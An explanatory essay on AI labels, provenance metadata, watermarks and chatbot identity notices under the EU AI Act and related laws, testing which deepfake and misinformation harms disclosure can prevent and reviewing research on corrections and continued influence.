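# AI labels and disclosure: which harms they prevent and which they miss

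## What AI labels, provenance records and AI notices are meant to do

AI disclosure means telling people that software made or altered what they are looking at, or that they are talking to software. The usual forms are a visible label on a picture or video, a hidden record inside the file, and a notice in a chat window. The European Union now requires all of these in at least some situations, and California and China have comparable laws. Each form works by correcting a false belief, so how much it helps depends on whether a false belief was causing the harm.

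Suppose a mother gets a phone call in her son's voice, asking for money at once. A fraudster has cloned the voice with AI from a recording of the son. If she knows that, the fraud fails, because it depends entirely on her believing that her son is calling. Now suppose a boy uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate and passes it round the school with an accurate "AI-generated" label printed across one corner. Everyone who opens it knows that it is fake, but a sexual picture of the girl is still circulating without her consent.

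Both are deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. The picture is also a sexual deepfake, a sexual or nude image or video of an identifiable person made with AI without that person's consent.

### The tools

An AI label is a visible statement (or, for sound alone, a spoken one) that someone made or altered an image, video, sound or text with AI. Most AI labels are process labels, such as "AI-generated", which tell people how the content was made. A harm label warns that content may mislead, whatever tools were used to make it. A platform could put "This video may mislead viewers" under a deepfake or under a genuine clip from which someone had cut the crucial sentence. Often only one kind of label applies. A harmless AI illustration of a castle should have a process label but doesn't need a harm label, and a process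 label would be wrong on a crude fake that somebody made by hand.

The EU's label is designed as a process label. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary rulebook that accompanies the EU's AI Act, explains that the label is meant to tell people that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. European law also has something closer to a harm label, but it is optional. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on media that falsely appears authentic, whether or not it was made with AI, among the measures that very large platforms may adopt against systemic risks.

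A provenance record is information about where a file came from and how it has changed since, stored in a form that people need a program to read. It can be stored as signed metadata in the same file as the picture or sound. The generating software records that AI produced the content and when, then digitally signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has edited the record since it was signed. However, the signature does not stop anyone from deleting the metadata, which leaves an ordinary file with no history. One example of signed metadata is the manifest format of C2PA, an industry coalition for content provenance. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) reads the Code as encouraging publishers to use that format if they want to record richer details.

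The other carrier is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or audio samples that a detector can find but people cannot perceive. It is harder to separate from the content than metadata is, and developers design it to survive alteration. Free-form text cannot carry metadata at all, and according to Bontcheva and colleagues, current techniques need at least 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, to watermark a passage with even basic reliability. A typical scam text message is therefore too short to watermark reliably.

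An AI-identity notice is a statement that the user is talking to an AI and not a person. The European Commission gives "You are interacting with an AI system" as sample wording. It rejects a line buried in the terms and conditions, a vague reference to an "assistant", and "this system uses LLMs", which describes the technology without making clear that the user is talking to an AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice and AI companions, and it wants the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

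None of these tools reveals what an AI system is trying to achieve. The EU's transparency rules do not require an intent disclosure, which is a statement of what the operator has told the system to achieve, such as changing the user's mind. The closest they come is the Commission's position that AI agents (systems that book, buy or negotiate for somebody) must disclose whom they are acting for.

### The steps between a disclosure and its effect

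For any of these tools to prevent a harm, a series of things has to happen, each depending on the one before:

1. Someone attaches the disclosure.
2. It survives copying, cropping and reposting.
3. The viewer notices it.
4. The viewer believes it.
5. It changes what the viewer believes about the content or the speaker.
6. It changes what the viewer feels or does.

A disclosure fully works only if all six steps succeed, so it can easily be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the previous one did, the disclosure fully works in about 53% of cases (0.9⁶). The 90% is a made-up figure, and the real rates surely differ from step to step.

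Most of the engineering goes into the early steps. Since no single marking technique currently meets the AI Act's standards for most content, Bontcheva and colleagues ask providers to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a watermark. A screenshot normally removes the metadata, but the watermark may survive. Providers who sign the Code also agree to prohibit users from removing metadata, although the drafters concede that nobody can guarantee that later users will comply. The drafters want visible labels embedded in the content itself and, where possible, repeated at intervals through a video, so that somebody who sees only a clip still sees the label.

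Whether people notice a label depends partly on its design and partly on how many labels they see. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of no longer seeing a notice that appears everywhere. In user tests of the EU's own label in several member states, people readily noticed every design, and versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than those without. These results concern whether people see and understand the label, and someone who does both can still be influenced by the picture.

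Steps four and five are separate, although they look like one. A viewer may accept that a picture of a flooded street is AI-made and still think that the street flooded. A user may know that a chatbot is a machine and still find its argument convincing, perhaps rightly. In the phone call, by contrast, the last three steps are nearly one, because once the mother believes that the voice is a clone, she has no reason left to send money.

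The later steps all concern the viewer, and none of the six concerns the person in the picture. That person can still benefit, perhaps considerably. A girl whose classmates would otherwise think she had posed for a nude photograph is better off if they know she did not. But disclosure helps her only by changing what other people believe. If she objects to the picture existing, or to her classmates looking at it, all six steps can succeed without addressing her objection.

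### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's disclosure duties are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The article divides these duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of chatbots, agents and other systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI | Cases where this is obvious; authorised crime-fighting uses |
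| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made | Standard editing; insubstantial changes; authorised crime-fighting uses |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits | Inform the people exposed to the system | Lawful crime-fighting uses |
| 50(4) | Deployers who make deepfakes or publish AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text under human review and editorial responsibility; authorised crime-fighting uses; a lighter duty for art and satire |

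A deployer has to label a deepfake with something people can see or hear without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough. A company that breaches this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with one extension. An amending regulation, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that systems launched on or after 2 August had no grace period, and that from 2 December the regulation also bans AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Chatbots had to identify themselves from August, even if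 they were already on the market. All of Article 50 now applies, but nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August.

These rules fit the two opening cases oddly. The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the European Commission gives as an example individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. So the boy at the school would have had no duty under the Act to add a label, although the company behind his app would still have had to put a machine-readable mark in the file. Anyone who regularly gains economic benefit from an activity counts as professional, so a fraudster who clones voices for a living presumably has to tell his victims that the voice is AI-generated, but he won't. The audio may well contain the provider's watermark, but a mother on the telephone cannot hear it. The only disclosure she could notice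 depends on the fraudster, who has the strongest reason to withhold it, even though this is the case where it would do the most good.

Platforms that only host content are not deployers either. Article 50 does not oblige them to preserve marks and labels, though the Commission strongly encourages them to do so.

### The Code of Practice and the EU label

Article 50 sets out what people must disclose but leaves the method fairly open. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, describes how to do it. Independent experts drafted it in two sections, one on marking and detection for providers and one on visible labels for deployers. Providers who sign must also supply a detection tool, free of charge in nearly all cases, so that journalists, researchers and the public can check whether their system made a file. Access to detectors for free-form text may be limited to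 verified experts, because these detectors are less reliable.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to everyone they cover, whether or not they sign. Signing is convenient because the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. Signatories can point to it when a regulator asks how they comply, while everyone else has to justify their own method. The European Commission's (2026) list had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, with 103 for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed as providers.

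Deployers may use a free EU icon or an equivalent of their own. The icon consists of the capital letters "AI" and comes in three versions: one with the word "generated", one with "modified" for content that AI has partly altered, and a plain one that deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer to. For audio without a screen, a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning replaces the icon.

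California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026. A separate Californian law covers companion chatbots. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and labels in the file's metadata.

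### Whom the rules protect

The European Commission says the European duties are meant to reduce the risks of "impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, and fraud". All of these, except perhaps manipulation, depend on someone being mistaken. The Commission also claims that transparency will help to uphold human dignity and privacy, a much more ambitious aim, but does not explain how a label would do this for someone who appears in a fake.

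Under the AI Act, content counts as a deepfake only if it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", and the Commission accepts that the audience's expectations matter to that test. A sexual image on a site that openly trades in AI fakes could therefore arguably fall outside the labelling duty, because the site's visitors are not fooled.

The same approach applies to who must be informed. For deepfakes, the Commission's list of "natural persons concerned" covers users and other people exposed to the content. It includes the girl in the school case only if she opens the picture herself. Her protection has to come from other law. The Commission notes that the labelling duty does not permit anyone to make or spread unlawful intimate images, and Bontcheva and colleagues add that a label does not remove any legal requirement to get the consent of the person shown.

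## Arguments about which harms need a deceived viewer

Only some harms from AI content would end if the content fooled nobody. The full-knowledge test is to suppose that everyone who encounters the content knows exactly what it is from the first moment, and ask what harm is left. This assumes that every step of disclosure up to the viewer's belief has succeeded, so no AI label can remove the harm that is left.

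"Exactly what it is" covers more than a process label or an AI-identity notice provides. Under the test, someone watching a fake video of a man admitting to a theft knows that he never said those words, and a chatbot's users know what its operator has told it to achieve. The test therefore gives an upper limit on the harm disclosure can prevent, and real disclosures will usually prevent less.

### Seven cases

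| Case | What full knowledge removes | What is left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | The victim's reason to pay | Almost nothing | Vanishes |
| False news | Belief in the invented event | Some influence on judgment; doubts about real footage | Shrinks |
| Fake confession | Belief that the person confessed | Suspicion about the underlying facts; pressure to respond | Shrinks |
| Political persuasion | Any advantage from hiding the speaker or the aim | The pull of the arguments | Shrinks or stays |
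| Sexual deepfake | Belief that the person posed | A sexual picture made and viewed without consent | Reputational harm shrinks; the rest mostly stays |
| Targeted ridicule | Often little, since the audience gets the joke | Humiliation; pressure to respond | Mostly stays |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Any belief that a person is replying | The attachment and the habit | Mostly stays |

Fraud clearly depends on a deceived viewer. False news is less clear. Someone who knows that a report is invented has no good reason to act on it, but false information can keep affecting people's judgments after they learn that it is false, an effect called continued influence. False news also affects how people treat genuine recordings. The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney call one such effect the "liar's dividend": once convincing fakes are common, a liar can more easily dismiss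 a real recording as fake. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) thinks that announcing fakes only partly solves this problem. Each announcement also reminds viewers that they could not have spotted the fake without it.

Knowing that a man's confession to a theft is fake does not tell viewers whether he stole. Regina Rini and Leah Cohen (2022) point out in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* that a fabricated statement may be true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and for several years de Rossi avoided discussing the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen argue that if somebody had instead circulated a deepfake of her announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to denounce it, and so either confirm or deny the rumour. If the press had known that the video was fake, the pressure on her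 to respond would have been weaker, but the question would still have been public.

Ridicule can harm someone even when hardly anyone believes it. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson orders an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson doesn't expect anyone to believe the rumour, but he wants to make the opponent deny it. In their modern version, somebody makes a deepfake of the act. Most people realise that it is probably fake and laugh anyway, journalists ask thinly veiled questions, and the politician ends up denying it on live television. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, which means illegitimately forcing someone to perform an unwanted speech act. They compare it to the self-criticisms that the Chinese Communist Party extracted under Mao. The comparison seems strained, because a politician who calls a press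 conference has more choice than a citizen facing the Party, but the politician has still had to make a denial he didn't want to make.

Whether disclosure prevents harm from persuasion depends on which fact was hidden. If a campaign's chatbot posed as a neighbour, or concealed its instructions to change the user's vote, a user who knew the truth would be free of whatever advantage the deception gave it, but its arguments could still persuade them. Being persuaded by a good argument is not obviously a harm, whoever makes it. A bad argument can still mislead someone who knows everything about the speaker, because that knowledge doesn't show whether a particular statistic is correct.

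Emotional dependence can also develop in a user who was never deceived. Someone can install a companion app, understand from the first day that it is software, and still neglect friends for it. An AI-identity notice would give this user no new information, though it would help a user who had come to think that a person was replying.

### Measuring how much a disclosure removes

For harms that shrink, it helps to know by how much. The share of the effect removed compares people who saw the content without a disclosure, people who saw it with one, and people who never saw it:

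share removed = (effect without disclosure − effect with disclosure) ÷ (effect without disclosure − no-exposure baseline)

In an example with invented numbers, researchers show some people a deepfake of a mayor taking a bribe, then ask everyone whether she is corrupt. Among people who never saw the video, 20% say yes, compared with 50% of those who saw it without a label and 29% of those who saw it with one. The video added 30 percentage points, and the label removed 21 of them, or 70%. The other 9 points remained despite the label.

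At 100%, labelled viewers judge the mayor the same way as people who never saw the video. The figure can exceed 100% if the label creates sympathy for her, and it falls below zero if the label lowers opinion of her further. It becomes unreliable when the unlabelled video has little effect. If that video moved opinion by only one point, a random error of half a point in the labelled group would change the figure by 50 percentage points. Without a group that never saw the video, researchers can measure how many points the label removed but can't calculate the figure, because they don't know the video's full effect.

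The figure describes only the people the researchers measured. In the example of the schoolgirl whose classmate made a nude picture of her, 60% of pupils who see it without a label might think it is real, against 3% of those who see it with one (these numbers are again invented). If the baseline is zero, the label has removed 95% of the false belief. The figure would be the same whether the girl was far less distressed than she would have been without the label or exactly as distressed, because it measures only the pupils' beliefs. Measuring the effect on her would mean comparing her distress with a labelled picture, with an unlabelled one and with no picture at all, which no researcher could ethically arrange.

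Percentages of viewers also don't show how many people saw the picture. If the label makes pupils feel freer to pass the picture on, more of them will see it, and the girl may be worse off even though the share removed has not changed.

### What can be wrong with a known fake

A known fake is one whose viewers know it is fake. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, the legal scholar Tsachi Keren-Paz (2025) uses the term for intimate images that a reasonable viewer would recognise as fake, either from their appearance or from a disclaimer. Philosophers and lawyers have given several explanations of how such an image can wrong someone.

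De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A warning can prevent the deception, because viewers are deceived only if they end up believing something false, but it does not address the person's objection. Her case for taking that objection seriously starts with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. She adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people do not "have" bodies but "are" bodies, which helps explain why misusing someone's face or voice is such a personal violation. She concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others from manipulating data representing their face or voice into highly realistic footage to which they would object. On this view, a pornographic deepfake wrongs its target even if she is the only person who ever sees it.

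That right is very broad. Read literally, it would also cover a clearly labelled satirical clip of a president, since the president would presumably object to it. De Ruiter leaves the right's exact scope for later work.

Claire Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, defends a narrower principle, that anyone who makes a pornographic picture of someone needs her consent. A picture can be "of" someone because she is identifiable in it or because it derives from a photograph of her, and Benn argues that both connections can survive doctoring. Accidental resemblance probably isn't enough, as in Hilary Putnam's example, which Benn borrows, of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The connection can also be too weak, as when somebody takes a single pixel of skin colour from a photograph. But an ordinary sexual deepfake is clearly of the person, and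 making it without her consent wrongs her whether or not any harm follows.

Benn doesn't think privacy explains the wrong, because a man who starts from a public, non-sexual photograph learns nothing about the woman's actual body or sex life and so only simulates an intrusion. Citron, by contrast, treats such fakes as violations of sexual privacy, which is roughly people's control over access to their bodies and intimate lives. Keren-Paz also defends a privacy claim, using the analogy that if a gene is private, so are all its variants. Because a person's naked body is private, he argues, any picture that purports to show it breaches her privacy, even if it is inaccurate. He is less certain about known fakes, because a picture declared to be false is closer to an opinion or a fantasy than to a revealed fact, but on balance he thinks the argument covers them. Labels make little difference to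 this dispute because they provide neither consent nor privacy.

Rini and Cohen are more concerned with power. On the forums where sexual deepfakes first spread, users requested videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts, so they knew the videos were fake. Rini and Cohen call this virtual domination, an extreme form of treating specific women as objects. Dana Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise argues that makers often aim to degrade the woman rather than to convince viewers that she did what the video shows.

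One harm that Rini and Cohen describe requires the victim to have doubts or false beliefs. In what they call panoptic gaslighting, someone keeps showing a person slightly altered videos of her recent past until she stops trusting her memory. They cite an experiment in which people signed false confessions after watching faked footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game. A label could be very effective against this harm if the victim saw and believed it.

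Keith Raymond Harris argues in *Video on Demand* (2021) that a video can harm the person it shows even if viewers don't believe it, because they may still associate that person with what they saw. A woman's colleagues might know that a sexual video of her is fake and still think of it whenever she speaks in a meeting.

Keren-Paz cites findings that fit this idea. Psychologists found that the statement "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as the statement that she did. In a more recent study, participants judged a person more negatively after satire than after direct criticism. Neither result concerns labelled deepfakes, so the support is indirect. Experiments on viewers could test Harris's claim if researchers asked what viewers feel about the person as well as whether they believe the video, but they could not settle whether Benn is right about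 consent.

### Private fantasy, creation and sharing

These accounts disagree most about fakes that nobody shares. Most people accept private sexual fantasies about real people, but think it wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without her consent. If the maker keeps the video to himself and she never finds out, neither the fantasy nor the video deceives anyone or damages her reputation, so it is hard to say why only the video is wrong. The philosopher Carl Öhman calls this problem the "pervert's dilemma".

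Öhman answers that the two acts, taken in isolation, don't differ in any relevant way, but that deepfake pornography is wrong as a social phenomenon because it plays a part in degrading women. Benn is sympathetic to this argument but objects that it doesn't explain the complaint of the particular woman in the video. Benn argues that the maker has already wronged her by using her image for pornography. Harris gives a different, partial answer, which is that even a video the viewer made probably strengthens associations more than imagination does.

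Keren-Paz regards private creation as a form of fantasy and would impose neither civil nor criminal liability for it. If the image gets out, however, he would hold the maker strictly liable, even if the leak was an accident. He also sees a strong case for liability if the woman depicted merely learns that the image exists. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in a briefing on law reform, support making creation itself a criminal offence. De Ruiter's principle seems to condemn private creation too, though she leaves open the detailed ethics of ordering and watching deepfakes.

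Sharing is less disputed. Benn treats distribution as a further act that needs consent, and Keren-Paz would make distributors liable even when a disclaimer accompanies the image. An AI label is no use before the image is shared, because the only viewer is the person who made it.

### Does the harm still rest on belief?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still suspect that the harm depends on someone believing the fake. Labels can be lost, and perhaps a known fake hurts because someone will eventually take it for real. Some of the victims de Ruiter quotes feared this. Kate called such videos "so horribly believable", and Amy worried that people might think she was the woman in the video. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* offers the sceptic some support, arguing that general scepticism about images would make deepfakes less harmful.

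A durable label would relieve some of that fear. But another victim, Tina, said it felt "weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be". Her complaint was not about what other people believe. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, the target of a sexual deepfake in 2018, could tell the woman in it was not her, and according to Mahr few people believed it was. She still received a torrent of abuse and rape threats. Keren-Paz adds that Ayyub went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and later censored what she posted online. These cases can't fully separate the two explanations, because some viewers may have been fooled.

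Genuine photographs provide a better argument, because leaking a real nude photograph obviously harms the person in it even if viewers believe nothing false. Keren-Paz quotes the legal scholar Nimmer, who argued in 1968 that a young woman would feel no less humiliated if the published nude turned out to be her face on someone else's body.

The sceptic can reply that victims are hurt because people think they have seen her real body, and that a label would correct this. Koplin and Bhatia (2026), in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, report that victims have described deepfakes as feeling like "real images" that let others "see them naked". We would need evidence to know whether victims would feel the same if every viewer knew the images were fake. The objection gives good reason to think that disclosure can reduce dignitary harm, meaning harm to a person's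 standing, sexual privacy or control over her own image, but it doesn't show that disclosure would eliminate it.

### Is it only offence?

Another objection is that a wrong without a false belief is mere offence, which people in a free society have to tolerate. Benn's emphasis on consent suggests a reply. Suppose that the woman in a labelled sexual deepfake had agreed to it. A passer-by who dislikes pornography would be just as offended, but she would no longer have a complaint, so her original complaint can't have been mere offence like his. *Deepfakes at face value* (2026) makes the related argument that people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image, and that a deepfake can override this interest without causing any harm. Many members of the public also seem to object to more than deception, since participants in an attitude study that Keren-Paz cites judged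 even labelled deepfakes blameworthy, harmful and deserving of punishment.

The objection is stronger against ridicule. Keren-Paz discusses a 2015 leaflet for a rock concert in Israel that showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half-undressed, with an armband somewhat like a swastika. He considers the armband vile but fair as a comment on her politics. He argues that the undressing was unfair because it used her sex to humiliate her and had nothing to do with her views. He accepts that sexual satire can be fair when it responds to a politician's own conduct. So a fake that viewers know is fake may wrong its target and still deserve protection as speech. Laws differ on how far a disclaimer excuses the maker.

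### Deceivers have no reason to label

The full-knowledge test assumes that the viewer knows the content is AI-generated, and fraud fails under that assumption. In practice, as with the cloned voice on the telephone, the fraudster would have to add the label and has every reason to leave it off. The same is true of anyone who wants the public to believe a false news clip or a fake confession.

High compliance can therefore be misleading. In another invented example, people with nothing to hide make 900 AI videos and deceivers make 100. If 90% of the honest makers and 2% of the deceivers add labels, 812 of the 1,000 videos are labelled, but 98 of the 100 deceptive ones are not. If viewers start to assume that unlabelled videos are genuine, those 98 could fool more people than they would with no labelling.

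The maker of a sexual deepfake may be willing to label it, since he can humiliate a woman or satisfy a customer even if no one believes the video is real. The people most likely to comply with a labelling duty could therefore be those whose labels prevent the least harm.

Some defences work without the deceiver's cooperation. Harris points out that people judge a video partly by its source, so they can reject a very realistic one from a dubious source and accept a poor one from a source they trust. A mother who gets an urgent call in her son's voice can hang up and ring his usual number. Trusted channels can also fail. In July 2020 hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. Harris proposes securing influential accounts better, since taking one over is still harder than making a deepfake.

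## Experiments on corrections and disclaimers before AI labels

Even when viewers see and believe a label, it may not undo the effect of the content. Psychologists were studying this problem decades before anyone labelled AI content, usually by giving people a false claim, correcting it and measuring how much of its effect remained. Corrections generally help, and sometimes remove nearly the whole effect. But in some experiments, people remembered the correction and still reasoned almost as if they had never read it.

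### The warehouse fire

The classic demonstration comes from Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan. Their best-known article on it appeared in 1994, but *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) had already reported an experiment with the same story. In that experiment, 64 students read a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire. For two of the three groups, the fifth message stated that a closet in the building contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and a later message from a police investigator stated that the closet had been empty before the fire. One of these groups read the retraction on the next page, and the other read it near the end of the booklet. The control group learned from the start that the closet was empty.

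After a ten-minute unrelated task, the students answered questions about the fire. Some questions were about facts in the messages, and others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim. A student who had fully absorbed the retraction would have no reason to answer with paint, gas or careless storage.

The control group gave an average of 1.3 answers of that kind, compared with 3.5 for the students who read the late retraction and 4.0 for those who read the immediate one. Everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the retraction. The immediate group had little chance to draw conclusions from the paint and gas before learning that they weren't there. Johnson and Seifert therefore concluded that people can keep using discredited information after a correction, as well as fail to revise what they inferred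 before it.

This experiment had no group that read about the paint and gas without a retraction, so it can't show how much the retraction reduced their influence. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) included such a group. Students who never saw a retraction averaged 3.88 inferences involving the paint and gas, and those who saw one averaged 3.40. A third group, who read only that a shop across the street sold such things, averaged 1.13. With that group as the baseline, the retraction removed about 17% of the effect ((3.88 − 3.40) ÷ (3.88 − 1.13)). The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero.

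However, when Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the students in this experiment blamed the paint and gas. Most of the influence appeared in answers to indirect questions, so a researcher who only asks people whether they believe a claim could miss much of its effect.

### Warnings in advance

An AI label usually appears with the content, whereas a retraction comes afterwards. A warning read in advance is therefore closer to a label in timing. In 2010 the psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang published two experiments on such warnings.

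In the first experiment, 125 students read about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people returning to their nursing home, and a later one told most groups that the passengers were not elderly. Some students first read a general warning that the media do not always check facts before releasing them. Others read a specific warning, which explained the continued influence of retracted information and gave two examples. For another group, the retraction added that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

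| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 | – |
| Retraction only | 4.04 | 20% |
| General warning and retraction | 3.36 | 34% |
| Specific warning and retraction | 2.12 | 58% |
| Retraction with an alternative | 2.22 | 56% |

The baseline in the last column is zero because students in the second experiment who read from the start that the passengers were hockey players never referred to old age. The 20% for a plain retraction is uncertain because that difference was not statistically significant.

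The second experiment combined the specific warning with the alternative. References fell by 78%, from 4.64 to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students who received both still made at least one. Ecker and his colleagues asked a small subgroup whether they had believed the correction. The seven who doubted it or were unsure made about as many references as the ten who believed it (1.29 and 1.30). The subgroup is too small to prove much, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who accept a correction stop using the claim.

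A bare "AI-generated" label seems more like the general warning than the specific one. It tells people that AI generated the content, but not what really happened or that the content may go on affecting them.

### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses combine the results of multiple experiments. Many of these analyses express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Others use the correlation *r*, where .35 is roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.75.

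*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and three colleagues, covered 6,878 people and found that corrections had a large effect (*d* between 1.14 and 1.33), but much of the misinformation's influence persisted (*d* between 0.75 and 1.06). *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a more moderate average effect of *r* = .35. Corrections worked much better against claims researchers had invented for the experiment (.48) than against real-world misinformation (.14), and were weaker in politics (.15) than in health (.27).

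Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, examined how much misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, the average effect was *r* = −.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1 and only just statistically significant. That is far smaller than what Chan and her colleagues found, so neither average can serve as a general measure of continued influence. Corrections worked worse when people had heard the claim several times or when the correction came late. They worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, but someone who spreads a deceptive deepfake is unlikely to correct it.

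A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of *d* = 0.11 in the paper's corrected version. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) objected to how they calculated this figure. Some experiments measure how far a correction reduces false belief, and others measure how much false belief is left. Chan and Albarracín counted the reductions as positive and the leftover belief as negative, then averaged the two. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging +5 for the pounds lost and −5 for the pounds not lost gives zero, even though the diet had an effect.

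When Simmons separated the two, corrections reduced false belief by *d* = 0.48, and belief persisted at *d* = 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. In their reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) counted only six such papers out of 52. They defended the combined figure partly because each kind of result, taken alone, showed signs of publication bias, in opposite directions. They also reported a separate correction effect of *d* = 0.39 and said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect.

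Simmons is right that the combined average doesn't show whether corrections work. Nor should his two figures be divided to conclude that corrections remove a little over half of the effect. According to Chan and Albarracin, only 28% of the experiments measured both outcomes, so the two figures come largely from different studies. Simmons himself warns readers not to cite his averages as estimates, because the studies are too different from one another.

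The dispute does not much change the practical conclusion. In its 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association judges that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's mental model. A student reading about the fire comes to think that paint and gas caused the toxic fumes and the explosions. The retraction removes that cause and leaves the fumes and explosions unexplained. When asked for an explanation, the student falls back on the paint and gas, preferring a complete account that is partly false to a correct one that is incomplete.

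This explanation predicts that a replacement cause should help, and it does. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some students a retraction along with evidence of arson, including petrol-soaked rags. These students made an average of 2.60 inferences involving paint and gas, compared with 4.14 after a plain retraction and 4.32 with no retraction. Students who read about the arson but not the paint and gas made 2.10. But the gap can't be the whole explanation, because students who received the arson evidence with the retraction still mentioned the paint and gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 among those who had never read about them.

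Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the mental-model account more directly. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then read a retraction. The sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers, and participants learned which before or after each statement. They also answered questions partway through about how they understood the story. Learning the source's credibility beforehand changed how much the original claim influenced participants, largely by changing how they understood the events. Learning it afterwards had no effect, even though they knew it when they made their judgments. If AI labels work similarly, a label at the start of a video should do more good than one at the end.

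The rival explanation is that people store both the claim and its correction, perhaps with a mental tag marking the claim as false, but fail to retrieve the correction. A later question brings the familiar claim to mind automatically, while recalling the tag takes effort. If people fail to recall it, they treat the claim as though it had never been corrected. On the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky suggests that advance warnings help partly because people tag the misinformation more effectively.

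The high recall in the warehouse experiments doesn't refute this explanation, because a student could remember the retraction when asked about it and still not think of it when asked about an insurance claim. Evidence over longer periods also supports it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people update their beliefs very well at first but the change rarely lasts, and that forgetting the correction predicts the return of the false belief. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders make corrections last significantly longer. The two explanations are compatible, and both may well be partly right.

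Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, ran three experiments on negative political claims and found that the claims still shaped people's attitudes after those people had accepted that they were false. This happened even when the correction was immediate, which is normally the best a fact-checking journalist can hope for. In one example, a fictional candidate was alleged to have taken donations from a convicted felon. People who read the allegation and its correction rated the candidate lower than people who read neither.

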